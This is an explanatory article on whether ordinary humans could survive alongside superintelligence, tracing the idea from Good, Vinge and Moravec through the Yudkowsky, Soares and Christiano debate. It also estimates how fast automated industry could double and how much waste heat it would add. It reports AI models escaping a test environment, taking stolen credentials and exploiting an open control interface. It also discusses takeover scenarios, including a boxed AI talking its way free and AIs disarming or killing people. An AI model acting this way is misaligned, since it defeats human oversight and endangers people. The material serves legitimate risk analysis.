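# Could ordinary humans persist after superintelligence? Scenarios in which humanity is left behind

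## What is a left-behind scenario?

A left-behind scenario is a future in which ordinary human societies continue while superintelligences, or those who control them, run most of the world's activity. A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Ordinary humans are biological people who have not merged with machines and do not control the most advanced AI. Almost everyone alive today fits this definition, including most citizens of the countries that lead in AI.

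In a left-behind scenario, people still live ordinary lives and raise children, perhaps quite contentedly, alongside an economy that has grown thousands or millions of times larger than theirs. This outcome falls between two better-known pictures of the future, one in which people direct very capable machines and share the proceeds, and another in which the machines kill everyone.

Factors of that size would come from industrial expansion as much as from intelligence. Industrial expansion here means rapid growth of factories, robots, computers and power plants that build more of themselves with little or no human labour. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, a wait that robots able to build other robots would remove. Nobody knows what the doubling time would be, but machinery that doubled once a year would grow about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty.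 By then, the economy of a neighbouring country that began at the same size and did not grow would be negligible by comparison.

Molecular nanotechnology could make the doubling even faster. It is a proposed form of manufacturing that builds objects with atomic precision, using machines that could also copy themselves. No such general-purpose machine exists, but a left-behind scenario does not depend on one, because ordinary robots and solar panels would lead to the same outcome more slowly.

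The party that pulls ahead may also be other people, such as a great power, a state strong enough to shape the international order, here by commanding the most advanced AI and industry. A village beside such a state might appeal to its officials, its rivals or, if it has them, its voters, but may have no one to petition if its neighbor is a superintelligence that answers to nobody.

As of December 2026, no known AI system fits the definition of superintelligence, though in some areas the gap has closed. AI has settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Physical industry still depends on human labour, and no factory builds another without it. Developers do not fully control their models. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó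 inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment in July, found a network vulnerability and obtained stolen credentials.

### Survival, self-government and influence

A society that machines have overtaken might keep some of three things and lose others: survival, self-government and influence over the wider world. Survival means that its people remain biological humans, stay alive and have descendants. Self-government means that they make their own rules about matters such as who may settle among them, what their children learn and which machines they allow. Influence over the wider world means that their choices still change what happens beyond their borders. Having one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, a prisoner survives without governing himself, and a small island state today can govern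 itself while having almost no say over the sea level.

Sorting futures by what people keep gives five outcomes.

| Outcome | What life rests on | Survival | Self-government | Influence outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed independence | People live from their own land and work, and nobody stronger interferes | Yes | Yes | Little or none |
| Protected enclave | A stronger party keeps others out of their territory | While the protection lasts | Largely, within limits the protector sets | Little or none |
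| Comfortable dependence | Machines or foreign states supply income, goods and safety | While the supply lasts | Partial, perhaps only on paper | Small and shrinking |
| Displacement | Expanding industry takes the land, energy or livelihoods people relied on | For some, for a time | Little or none | None |
| Extinction | Nothing | No | No | None |

An enclave is a territory in which ordinary humans live largely by their own rules inside a world they do not control. It may be independent or protected, and the two could look identical from the inside until somebody outside wants the land. An independent community then has only its own strength, which is negligible by assumption, so it stays independent only as long as nobody stronger has a use for its territory. A protected community has a guardian to defend it, but depends on that guardian's health, motives and patience. The line between a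 protected enclave and comfortable dependence is also blurred. A protector that begins by keeping bulldozers out may go on to send medicine and then food, until after two generations nobody in the enclave remembers how to farm.

The scenarios in the table involve two kinds of loss. Relative disempowerment means that people stay comfortable, or grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. Absolute disempowerment means that they lose so much that they can no longer secure what they need to live. Suppose human incomes double while total output grows a thousandfold. People who began with all of the output end with 0.2 percent of it. They can buy more at the supermarket than their grandparents could, but when they bid for land or electricity, they compete with whoever holds the other 99.8 percent. Relative loss can become absolute if they are outbid for what they need to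 live, even if nobody intends harm. Much of the disagreement about left-behind futures concerns whether this would happen.

### Good, Drexler and Vinge

The phrase "left behind" goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that human intelligence would be "left far behind".

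Good meant that human intelligence would fall behind, but he did not conclude that humans would come to harm. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control, and later writers' worries centre on whether that condition would hold.

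In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines that assemble things atom by atom and make copies of themselves. In Good's explosion, machines design better machines. Drexler's machines would build those designs, and their number would double with each round of copying, so a lead in ideas could very quickly become a lead in factories and weapons.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put the two together at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He disagreed with Good, arguing that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought prohibition would fail, because every advance in automation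 brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

Drexler had hoped that people could confine superhuman machines, with physical barriers or built-in rules, and use their results safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which you are locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than you do, so that a year for you is about half a minute for them. Over several years of your time, he argued, you would surely find some "helpful advice" to give them that happened to set you free. As for built-in rules, he thought that any set strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, and that competition would then favour the unrestricted model. This second argument is stronger because it doesn't assume that a machine can outwit the people confining it, only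 that developers compete and that safety rules make machines less capable.

Vinge listed physical extinction among the possible results, and repeated Drexler's dark remark that governments with nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens. He also imagined a more pleasant outcome. A willing servant with a thousand times a person's abilities could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time to itself. People would live among "benevolent gods" in a universe they never really understood. This is a left-behind scenario, though Vinge didn't explain what would keep the gods benevolent.

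### Moravec's long retirement

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to describe such a scenario. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second and projected that computers would match it around 2028. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes how people might live afterwards, with enough detail about institutions that a reader can check whether the parts are consistent with each other.

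He began with an accounting problem that arises if robots take over farming and manufacturing and people are left to earn a living by entertaining and serving one another. Service workers today get their money from customers who work in the primary industries. When those customers lose their jobs, money still flows into the industries but stops coming back, because robots don't buy services. In the extreme case, essential goods pile up in warehouses because nobody can afford them.

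Shareholders would escape this, since they collect dividends without working. But that would leave a small class of hereditary capitalists with everyone else competing to serve them, and Moravec expected the majority to vote the arrangement down. As a remedy, James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec himself proposed using social security in the United States. Governments would tax the robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He called the result "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

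In Moravec's account, the pensioners have spread out by about 2050. Big cities lose their economic purpose, and people regroup into what he called tribes, each with its own customs, many of them odd. Some choose a comfortable imitation of an earlier age, "as the Amish today". Others change human nature as far as the law allows. As evidence that people can live well without necessary work, he pointed to the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers do what robots would do in his scenario, and to Switzerland, which he admired for being prosperous and a little dull. These examples show that unearned comfort need not wreck a society, but they are weak evidence about safety, because the foreign workers in Kuwait were not cleverer than the Kuwaitis, let alone by the thousandfold margin Vinge described.

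Moravec relied on several controls to keep the robot companies paying taxes. Only humans would vote, and they would write the tax laws. He expected few qualms about this, because a designer can build a robot to enjoy its service. The companies would need income to pay their taxes, and most of it would come from human customers, so they would compete to please people. The law would also be built into the machines. Powerful reasoning modules would plan what a company does, but much simpler modules would score the possible outcomes as good or bad. People would dictate the contents of these simpler modules, which could include the whole body of corporate law with human rights attached. Such a company would have no wish to cheat. If one went wrong through accident or malice, "police" clauses would oblige the others to cut off its services or suppress it by force, and antitrust clauses would split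 any company that grew too large.

The scheme is more careful than most that followed it. The state taxes the robot companies and gives the money to people, who spend it on the companies' products, which lets the companies pay their taxes. Nothing physical in this loop makes the companies need humans. They need customers only because they owe tax, and they owe tax because of a law written into their software. Without this legal obligation, they could do without customers altogether.

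Even when it works as intended, the arrangement leaves people less free than it appears to. Moravec expected companies competing for customers to build ever more accurate models of human psychology, and then to steer those customers with small cues "like adults redirecting toddlers". The customers are also the voters on whom every other control depends, but Moravec mentioned the steering only in passing and did not connect it to voting. In the terms of the table, his pensioners live in comfortable dependence, with unusual formal power because on paper they control the companies that support them. His imitation-Amish live in an enclave inside that dependence, protected by the same robot police.

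People who want more than this can leave Earth. Moravec saw that a person who turned into an expandable robot would be a dangerous neighbour, since corporate law would not bind someone who had started out human. A ban would push such conversions underground and lead to ugly confrontations, so he proposed a compromise. People on Earth may improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wants to go further must renounce legal standing as a human being, which includes police protection, subsidised income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In exchange, they get complete freedom and a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable homestead in space. He even imagined that voters might let one copy of a person stay behind, adjusted to prefer staying, while a bolder copy left.

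This rule has real merits as a way of living together on one planet. People can choose whether to become machines or remain human. Anything that would disrupt life on Earth goes elsewhere, and the people who stay never have to compete for land with the people who leave.

### Who defends Earth?

The trouble begins when high taxes on large, dangerous facilities push companies' research off the planet, and competition for Earth's demanding customers makes that research ever larger. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid could use local ore and sunlight to grow to almost any size. While the parent company thrives, its space division stays tied to Earth's market and rules. But in Moravec's economy, the competition that keeps companies serving people also makes them fail constantly. A division whose parent goes bankrupt joins the emigrants as what he called an "Ex". It rarely meets a situation that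 would trigger its built-in laws, and it keeps redesigning itself without human voters to direct the changes, so the laws become less important.

Moravec mentioned defence in one sentence, in the part of the essay about 2050, where he remarked that the companies' police clauses might grow to cover the whole planet in answer to threats from elsewhere in the solar system. He did not return to the subject in "The Long Run", the part covering 2100 and beyond. There he wrote that the space frontier develops faster than "Earth's tame economy" because it has fewer restrictions and more competition. An entity that fails to keep up is likely to be eaten, its matter and energy put to another's purposes, and he thought this might be the routine fate of humans who stay too long on Earth before emigrating. He did not ask why humans who never emigrate would be spared.

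Moravec gives some reasons for restraint in the same pages. Space is big, and superintelligence could grow for a very long time before it noticeably affected the galaxy. Former companies might keep much of their old corporate law out of habit, and former humans might stay decent. Beings who live forever and remember billions of acquaintances would also value a reputation for honesty, since cheats get fewer partners. These reasons have some weight, but Moravec offered them mainly as reasons for the Exes to deal fairly with one another. A good reputation is worth having among those who can trade with you or retaliate, and by his own account Earth's pensioners could do little of either.

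Two years later, Moravec drew the conclusion himself in an interview with Charles Platt for *Wired*, published as *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995). Platt said that a second set of rules to catch machines that broke the first set sounded unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, adding that everything would depend on how people made the machines and the laws that governed them. He then supposed that a company went out of business and left its research division in space with no supervision. The result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines would soon use up the local materials and sunlight, outstrip those on Earth and expand towards the planet. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, and he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

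The 1993 account already included the bankrupt company and the faster evolution in space. The later account drops the assumption that the strongest machines within reach of Earth will keep answering to people on Earth. Pensions, votes, customers and built-in law all depend on that assumption, and it doesn't hold for an orphaned division, which sells nothing to people, pays no tax, and runs software that nobody on Earth can update. People are then protected only by the strength of Earth's defenders, who fall behind because of the same constraints that made them trustworthy. They have human rights law built in, they split up when they grow too big, and they pay for everybody's retirement. Vinge's point that safety rules reduce ability applies to these defenders, since nothing forces machines in space to accept the same limits.

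In *The Senses Have no Future*, Moravec (1997) writes that the "conservative, somewhat backward" robots that guard Earth "will be helpless" against a wave of machinery that subverts the material they are made of. He says biological humans could become robots themselves or "retire into obscurity".

A more careful Earth might conceivably fix the scheme by forbidding companies to leave working divisions behind, or by occupying the asteroids with its own police before anyone else arrived. An early lead would help, since the defender's growth compounds too. But the police would have to watch the whole solar system indefinitely, including the emigrants, which would end the freedom the exit rule had promised them. The police would also have to grow about as fast as anything they might need to stop. They would then no longer be tame, so the problem of control would shift to the police themselves,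 and voters who live off the taxes they pay would have to trust their inbuilt laws to survive the growth.

Moravec's doubts are speculative and should be discounted somewhat. He told Platt that his projection was at least 50 percent probable but did not explain how he reached that figure. He also predicted general-purpose household and factory robots by 2010, which proved too early. In *Mind Children*, as Infobae recalled, he had already written of a world in which cultural change sweeps humanity away and its own artificial creations displace it, so his later doubts were not a turn from hope to gloom. He thought the long retirement he described in 1993 was achievable as an interlude, and never claimed it would last forever.

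He was also cheerful about the ending. "I don't consider it a demise," he told Platt, because the robots would be a continuation of humanity, as children are. He expected them to take an interest in their origins and to re-create human civilisation in simulation, down to the atoms. He saw this as a kind of survival, but it is extinction under the definition of a left-behind scenario, since no ordinary human would be left. Quite a lot of apparent optimism about people living alongside superintelligence depends on counting robot successors or simulated people as survivors, so it is worth checking whether the survivors in any hopeful forecast still have biological bodies.

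The 1993 scheme also assumed that people would write the modules that set a robot company's goals, but developers do not build today's large models that way. They train a neural network on data, which gives it its abilities, and then adjust its behaviour by reinforcing good answers and penalising bad ones. Moravec had expected hand-designed modules and thought neural networks were a dead end. In his 1993 scenario, machines outgrew their laws only after a bankruptcy in the asteroid belt. In July 2026 *New York* magazine published a rare interview with him by the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans. According to Infobae, he said that people will have to make way for the machines because neural networks already get around the restrictions people put on them so readily.

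## Would a superintelligence that did not care about people leave Earth alone?

In Moravec's account, the machines that a bankrupt company leaves in the asteroid belt are indifferent to people, meaning that they value human survival neither positively nor negatively. Some people find indifference reassuring, because Earth is a tiny part of the solar system and machines with no interest in people might mine asteroids and leave the planet alone. Moravec also gave the size of space as a reason to expect restraint.

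### The price of a gap in the swarm

Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. Sunlight spreads out evenly, so at Earth's distance *d* from the Sun it covers a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*², so it intercepts a fraction *R*²/(4*d*²) of the light. With a radius of 6,370 kilometres and a distance of about 150 million kilometres, that fraction is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

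If machines built a Dyson swarm around the sun, a vast set of collectors that captures most of its light, they would have to leave a gap that always pointed at Earth to keep its plants alive. They would lose one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) that the loss being small is not enough reason to expect machines to accept it. He compares it to $77 of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion, which Arnault will not send you just because he wouldn't miss it.

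An agent spares something when it values that thing more than what it gives up by sparing it. Leaving Earth alone would mean giving up only a small share of the solar system's resources, but an AI that places no value on people would not give up even that for them. Yudkowsky also considered an AI that wanted people to live. A human body uses about 100 watts, so all of humanity uses roughly 800 gigawatts, a minute fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing food takes a good deal more energy, but such an AI could supply it even in a much smaller solar system.

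Readers objected that Arnault is a poor example, since he has given something like $100 million to charity. They also pointed out that people would be asking to keep what they already have, which is a more sympathetic request than asking for a gift. Both are fair comments about Arnault, who has causes he cares about and would presumably feel bad about evicting someone. They don't help with an AI that lacks such feelings. Nor does random generosity. If Arnault threw $77 at things until his money ran out, he would get through fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more than three billion things on which a person could spend $77. (Yudkowsky also denies that people could buy the sunlight by trading for it, because machines could put it to better use themselves.)

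All of this assumes indifference, and it disposes only of the hope that rests on the size of space.

### Would any AI want the whole Sun?

Yudkowsky also has to show that at least one AI would take all the sunlight instead of a few gigawatts. His simplest reason is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Customers pay for systems that solve hard problems, and that takes persistence. As an example of that persistence, he pointed to o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on computer-security puzzles. One puzzle could not be solved as intended because its target software had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a fresh copy of the target with an instruction to print the secret text.

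The episode is good evidence that o1 could pursue a goal persistently, but only weak evidence that it would keep seeking more after reaching it. The task was over once o1 had the secret text, and nothing suggests that it would have sought a second one. Many aims could likewise be pursued tenaciously up to a point and then dropped.

His more technical argument concerns agents that settle for any outcome that is good enough. An AI whose only aim is to keep one greenhouse at 20 degrees would need very little power. But it might build a helper that pursues the same aim without limit, because that outcome is also good enough and its aims give it no reason to avoid the side effects. Uncertainty could also lead a modest AI to keep adding safeguards, since a spare power station makes the greenhouse slightly safer, as does a second spare or a close watch on anyone who might interfere.

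These arguments show only that modest aims could lead to unlimited expansion, and Yudkowsky needs a stronger conclusion. An AI that settles for good enough might or might not build the fanatical helper. An AI that maximises its chance of success has a reason to keep adding safeguards, but one that stops at 99.9 percent would not need the second spare power station. If developers could reliably limit an AI's effort and side effects as well as its goal, it would probably leave the Sun alone. Yudkowsky answers that training produces a jumble of goals that nobody chose. If even one of those goals has no upper limit, the AI will always have a use for more energy.

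Competition gives his premise firmer support. If 999 of a thousand AIs are content with a few gigawatts each, but the last one doubles its industry every year, the others' restraint soon hardly matters. They could stop it early, and would have good reason to, since it would eventually take the energy they need too. But they would then have to keep watch indefinitely, like Moravec's robot police. Humans would be safer with a single modest AI that had already eliminated its rivals than with many modest AIs that had not.

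*On Eating the Sun*, an essay on why advanced AI would dismantle the Sun for its mass and energy, argues that competing AIs would convert it into machines to gain power over their rivals. A coordinated group might be more cautious about irreversible steps, but the essay argues that it would still go ahead because it could later turn those machines into other machines. This reasoning doesn't extend to a biosphere, which AIs couldn't restore by rearranging computers unless they had very detailed records of it. Coordinated AIs that placed some value on keeping their options open might therefore hesitate over Earth for a while. The essay gives 10,000 years as a conservative deadline for dismantling the Sun, but predicts that a superintelligence would need only a few years.

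### Earth as a supply of materials

Machines that start on Earth start with Earth's materials. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) note in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* that humans evolved with no particular interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, but dig enormous pit mines because so many of the things they want contain metal. An AI that cared only about proving theorems would still need computers, and therefore ore to build them and electricity to run them.

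Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and co-author, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) that an AI indifferent to people would kill them. He began with the energy in living things, estimating from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same spot. The figure is about right for land, but the gain is small, since an AI could get the same energy by putting out solar panels and waiting ten days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares at length, called it a rounding error.

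For an indifferent AI, though, even a tiny net gain is reason enough to take Earth's resources. Soares argued that the AI does not have to choose between the biosphere and the asteroids. It can have both, and will take the biosphere if the energy there exceeds the energy needed to collect it. The comparison with the rest of the solar system, on which the hopeful view depends, does not affect that decision.

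He added that a biosphere the AI left alone would freeze once a swarm enclosed the Sun. This may be slightly wrong, because collectors that use sunlight to run machines must release that energy as heat, and some of it would reach Earth as infrared radiation. The planet might be cold but not frozen solid. Crops don't grow in infrared light, though, so the farmers would still starve.

Soares's other reason was that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious competitor. He thought it would be easier to take humanity apart than to monitor everybody forever while people tried to evade it. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, replied that several superintelligent guards for every human being would use little energy compared with human bodies. Christiano thought an advanced civilisation could reduce the threat from humans to almost nothing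 with less than a trillionth of its resources.

Neither reply settles what an indifferent AI would do, because guarding against humans takes resources and the AI places no value on their lives. But Soares's reasoning supports disarming humans better than it supports exterminating them. Building a superintelligence requires advanced chips, which come from a few large, fragile factories. An AI could remove most of the danger by destroying those factories and the data centres, then checking occasionally that nobody had rebuilt them. People might survive that, at least for a time, in a poorer world with no computers. Whether the AI would stop there depends on whether killing billions of scattered people is more trouble than checking on them, and for a sufficiently capable machine it might not be.

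### How fast could automated industry double?

Christiano thought the by-products of rapid industrialisation were a more plausible and much more important danger than a Dyson sphere. Factories spreading across Earth could make it unliveable even without any loss of sunlight. How soon this could happen depends on how quickly industry can copy itself.

The most detailed estimate is in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He used US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, how much equipment it holds and how fast the equipment wears out. He assumed that robots and computers did all the work, using the production methods of 2017, and that the economy reinvested all its output in growth. Some of the output then becomes materials for making other goods, some replaces worn-out equipment,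 and the rest becomes new equipment.

In an economy with a single industry, if each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials, requires *r* dollars of replacements and needs a stock of equipment worth *b* dollars, the fastest possible growth rate is (1 − *a* − *r*)/*b*. With invented figures of 40 cents for *a*, 10 cents for *r* and 80 cents for *b*, the rate is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63 a year, and output doubles in a little over thirteen months. Binder solved the same problem for all 398 industries at once and then added complications. These are his results for factories that run around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance.

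| Assumption, added to those above it | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Today's economy could not start at these speeds, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that the first doubling of total output would take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

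Most economists expect much slower growth. Binder cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 1 percent to American output over a decade, but objects that it assumes AI will stay roughly as capable as it was in 2023. He argues that forecasts of slow growth assume full automation won't happen. That seems right, but his own estimate depends on full automation happening. He calculates that if one task in twenty still needed a person, output could grow twentyfold before a shortage of workers limited it. He expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks by then, but if they couldn't, growth would stall between the fourth and fifth doublings.

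Some of the other limits on growth would not apply to an indifferent superintelligence in control of industry. Consumers use up output that could have gone into new factories, and voters may object to smelters near their homes, but the superintelligence would not have to satisfy consumers or wait for planning permission. The doubling time of 14 months is therefore a better guide to its growth than the 26 months in the last row, and better technology would shorten it further.

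Physical limits on growth wouldn't protect people either. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth, finds it very unlikely that physical limits would block such growth this century, since energy use could rise a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. People would be in danger well before energy use rose that much.

### Waste heat

Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so if industry adds heat, Earth warms until it radiates the added heat away too. This would happen even if industry emitted no greenhouse gases.

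*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts human energy use at about 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts). Earth absorbs roughly 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, about 70 percent of what reaches it, so human energy use adds less than one part in 6,000 to that heat. Averaged over the planet's surface, human energy use is 0.04 watts per square metre, a figure also given in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024).

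Six doublings would multiply energy use by 64, from 20 terawatts to 1,280, or about 1 percent of absorbed sunlight. The added heat would rise to 2.5 watts per square metre. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), an annual briefing by climate scientists, puts the net effect of all human influences on the planet's energy balance, mostly from greenhouse gases, at 3.10 watts per square metre in 2025. Six doublings would therefore add about four-fifths as much heating as people have caused since the industrial revolution, and seven would add well over the full amount.

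Balbi and Lingam derive a formula for the warming. If *Q* is the added heat, *S* the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre) and *A* the share that Earth reflects (0.3), the temperature rises by the fraction (1 + 4*Q*/[(1 − *A*)*S*])^¼ − 1. With Earth's average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C) as the starting point, the formula gives these results.

| Doublings from today | Power (terawatts) | Added heat (W/m²) | Warming (°C) |
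|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | 3 |
| 9 | 10,240 | 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 40 | 11 |
| 12 | 81,920 | 161 | 40 |

Balbi and Lingam cite studies in which a rapid rise of 6 degrees could bring down biodiversity worldwide, and a rise of 12 degrees would make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. With a rise of about 42 degrees, the planet would start to lose its water to space. The formula probably understates the early warming, because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere that amplify it. According to the briefing, human-caused warming had reached 1.37°C in 2025, and about 1.12 of the 3.10 watts was still accumulating as heat, chiefly in the oceans. These figures suggest that each watt per square metre the planet has adjusted to has caused about 0.7 degrees of warming, so 2.5 watts would eventually add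 about 1.7 degrees to the warming already under way.

This table and Binder's estimates give a rough timetable. If energy use took six years to double twice, as he expects for electricity, and then doubled every one to two years, it would reach its sixth doubling ten to fourteen years after full automation and its ninth three to six years later. The oceans would delay the warming somewhat. Nachtrieb and Smith instead extend the recent growth in AI's electricity use, 15 percent a year, and find that Earth would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, points out that people would die long before the water boiled. But AI accounted for only 1.5 percent of electricity use in 2024, and Nachtrieb and Smith apply its growth rate to all human energy use, so on their own assumptions the date should be some decades later.

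Molecular nanotechnology would shorten all of these timetables. The Spectator describes a fictional scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence in which tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil. Starting from a single one-kilowatt generator, their combined output would pass 1,280 terawatts in about forty hours, though no known machine can do anything like this.

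### Energy sources that heat the planet

How much heat power use adds to Earth depends on the source. Coal, oil, gas, nuclear fission and fusion add heat because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel. Power beamed down from collectors in space also adds heat, because the sunlight they collect would otherwise have missed Earth. Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power add little or none directly.

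Most of the sunlight that solar panels collect on the ground would have heated Earth anyway. The panels add heat only by absorbing light that the surface used to reflect. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add only 30 percent as much heat as a fusion plant of the same output. Real panels do worse, because one that turns a fifth of the light into electricity has to cover five times as much ground as a perfect one. On pale desert sand it could add as much heat as the electricity it delivers, but on dark ocean it would add very little.

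Industry that ran on solar panels would spare people the heat, but its growth would be limited by land and it would take their fields. If panels produced 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, then generating 1,280 terawatts would take 32 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Africa and more than a fifth of all the land on Earth. Two more doublings would cover most of the rest.

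An indifferent AI would also have no reason to prefer solar panels. In Binder's model, an economy that runs on fossil fuels can grow at a rate of 0.58 a year even when oil and gas cost five times as much, compared with 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.45 for solar power with batteries. After ten years, the nuclear economy would be about 65 percent larger than the solar one, and the fossil-fuel economy would stay ahead of both for as long as its fuel lasted. Binder assumes that an economy run for people would give up coal because of the climate, but an indifferent AI would burn it if it were cheap. The carbon dioxide would then do its damage before the waste heat did. Burning a tenth of the coal that Nachtrieb and Smith list would release roughly 5,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 130 years of emissions at today's rate. An industry using 1,280 terawatts would burn that much coal in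 less than eighteen months.

### Would the factories leave first?

If a superintelligence is indifferent to people, the best hope for Earth is that industry moves into space before it has doubled many times. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) argues that carbon-free power only postpones the heat problem, and that continued growth would eventually require moving energy-intensive production off the planet. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX sells rocket launches, expects some of this move to happen very soon. According to notes on an interview titled *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, he thinks solar panels work five times better in orbit, where there is no night or weather, and that cheap launches will make it the cheapest place for AI. Computers in orbit would radiate their heat directly into space.

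Physics gives some support to the idea that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes about 63 megajoules, and a light solar panel that produced 100 watts per kilogram would return that energy in about a week. Rockets waste most of the energy in their fuel, so it would take longer in practice, but probably months rather than decades. An AI planning to use a large part of the Sun's output would have to leave Earth eventually. Going from 20 terawatts to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings, and Earth would become too hot for people after the first dozen or so at most.

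Moving computers into orbit would leave the factories for chips, solar panels and rockets on the ground, and more launches would require more factories. Growth on Earth could stop only when industry in space could mine its own ore and build its own machines. Even then, an indifferent AI would shut down its plants on Earth only if they were no longer worth running, and nothing would prevent it from expanding in both places at once. High temperatures would matter to it somewhat, because computers are harder to cool in hot surroundings, but machinery can work in conditions that would kill a person.

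Christiano guessed that keeping Earth liveable would slow such a development by about a month, rather than a year. He thought people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's views about the speed of progress should expect a delay of only hours or days. An indifferent AI would still have no reason to accept the delay, even without competitors. Competitors would give it a strong reason to avoid the delay because, as Christiano observed, a lead of a few days during a conflict between AIs could decide who got most of the resources.

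If the dangerous doublings took place in space, Earth would keep most of its sunlight until quite late. Collectors spread evenly around the Sun would block less than 1 percent of Earth's light until seven doublings before they blocked all of it. At one doubling a year, people would go from barely measurable dimming to darkness in about seven years. Until those last years they could farm much as before, provided the departing AI had not worried about rivals. If Soares is right about rivals, the AI would have destroyed humanity's chip factories before it left.

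## How much would AIs have to care about people to spare them?

An AI that valued people very slightly might let them live if doing so took few enough of its resources, whereas an indifferent AI would give up nothing to keep them alive. Christiano made this argument in 2023, replying to Soares in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually get. He thought even a tiny preference about whether people live or die would therefore outweigh the value of their land and energy, and that Soares should have been discussing that preference.

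A trillionth of the world's output today is about $100 a year. Christiano thought most human societies would spend far more than that on things such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that people are fairly sure do not exist. He saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would lack a similarly small concern for the civilisation that built it. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, but he considered complete indifference a less likely cause than war between AIs, killing during the takeover, or a preference that conflicts with human survival.

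Soares answered that he had written only about AIs that do not care at all. He also thinks that getting a superintelligence to care even slightly would be almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values. The two men therefore agree about what an indifferent AI would do but disagree about how likely AIs are to be that indifferent.

### The price of a delay

An expanding AI would give up very little by sparing people, because nearly everything it could ever own lies in other galaxies. Earth's metals and sunlight are negligible by comparison, so the AI's main loss would be the time it spent protecting people. Because space is expanding, nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach a galaxy more than about 16 billion light-years away. That limit shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume varies with the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses about 3/16,000,000,000 of the reachable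 universe, or one part in five billion, and a month's delay loses one part in sixty-four billion.

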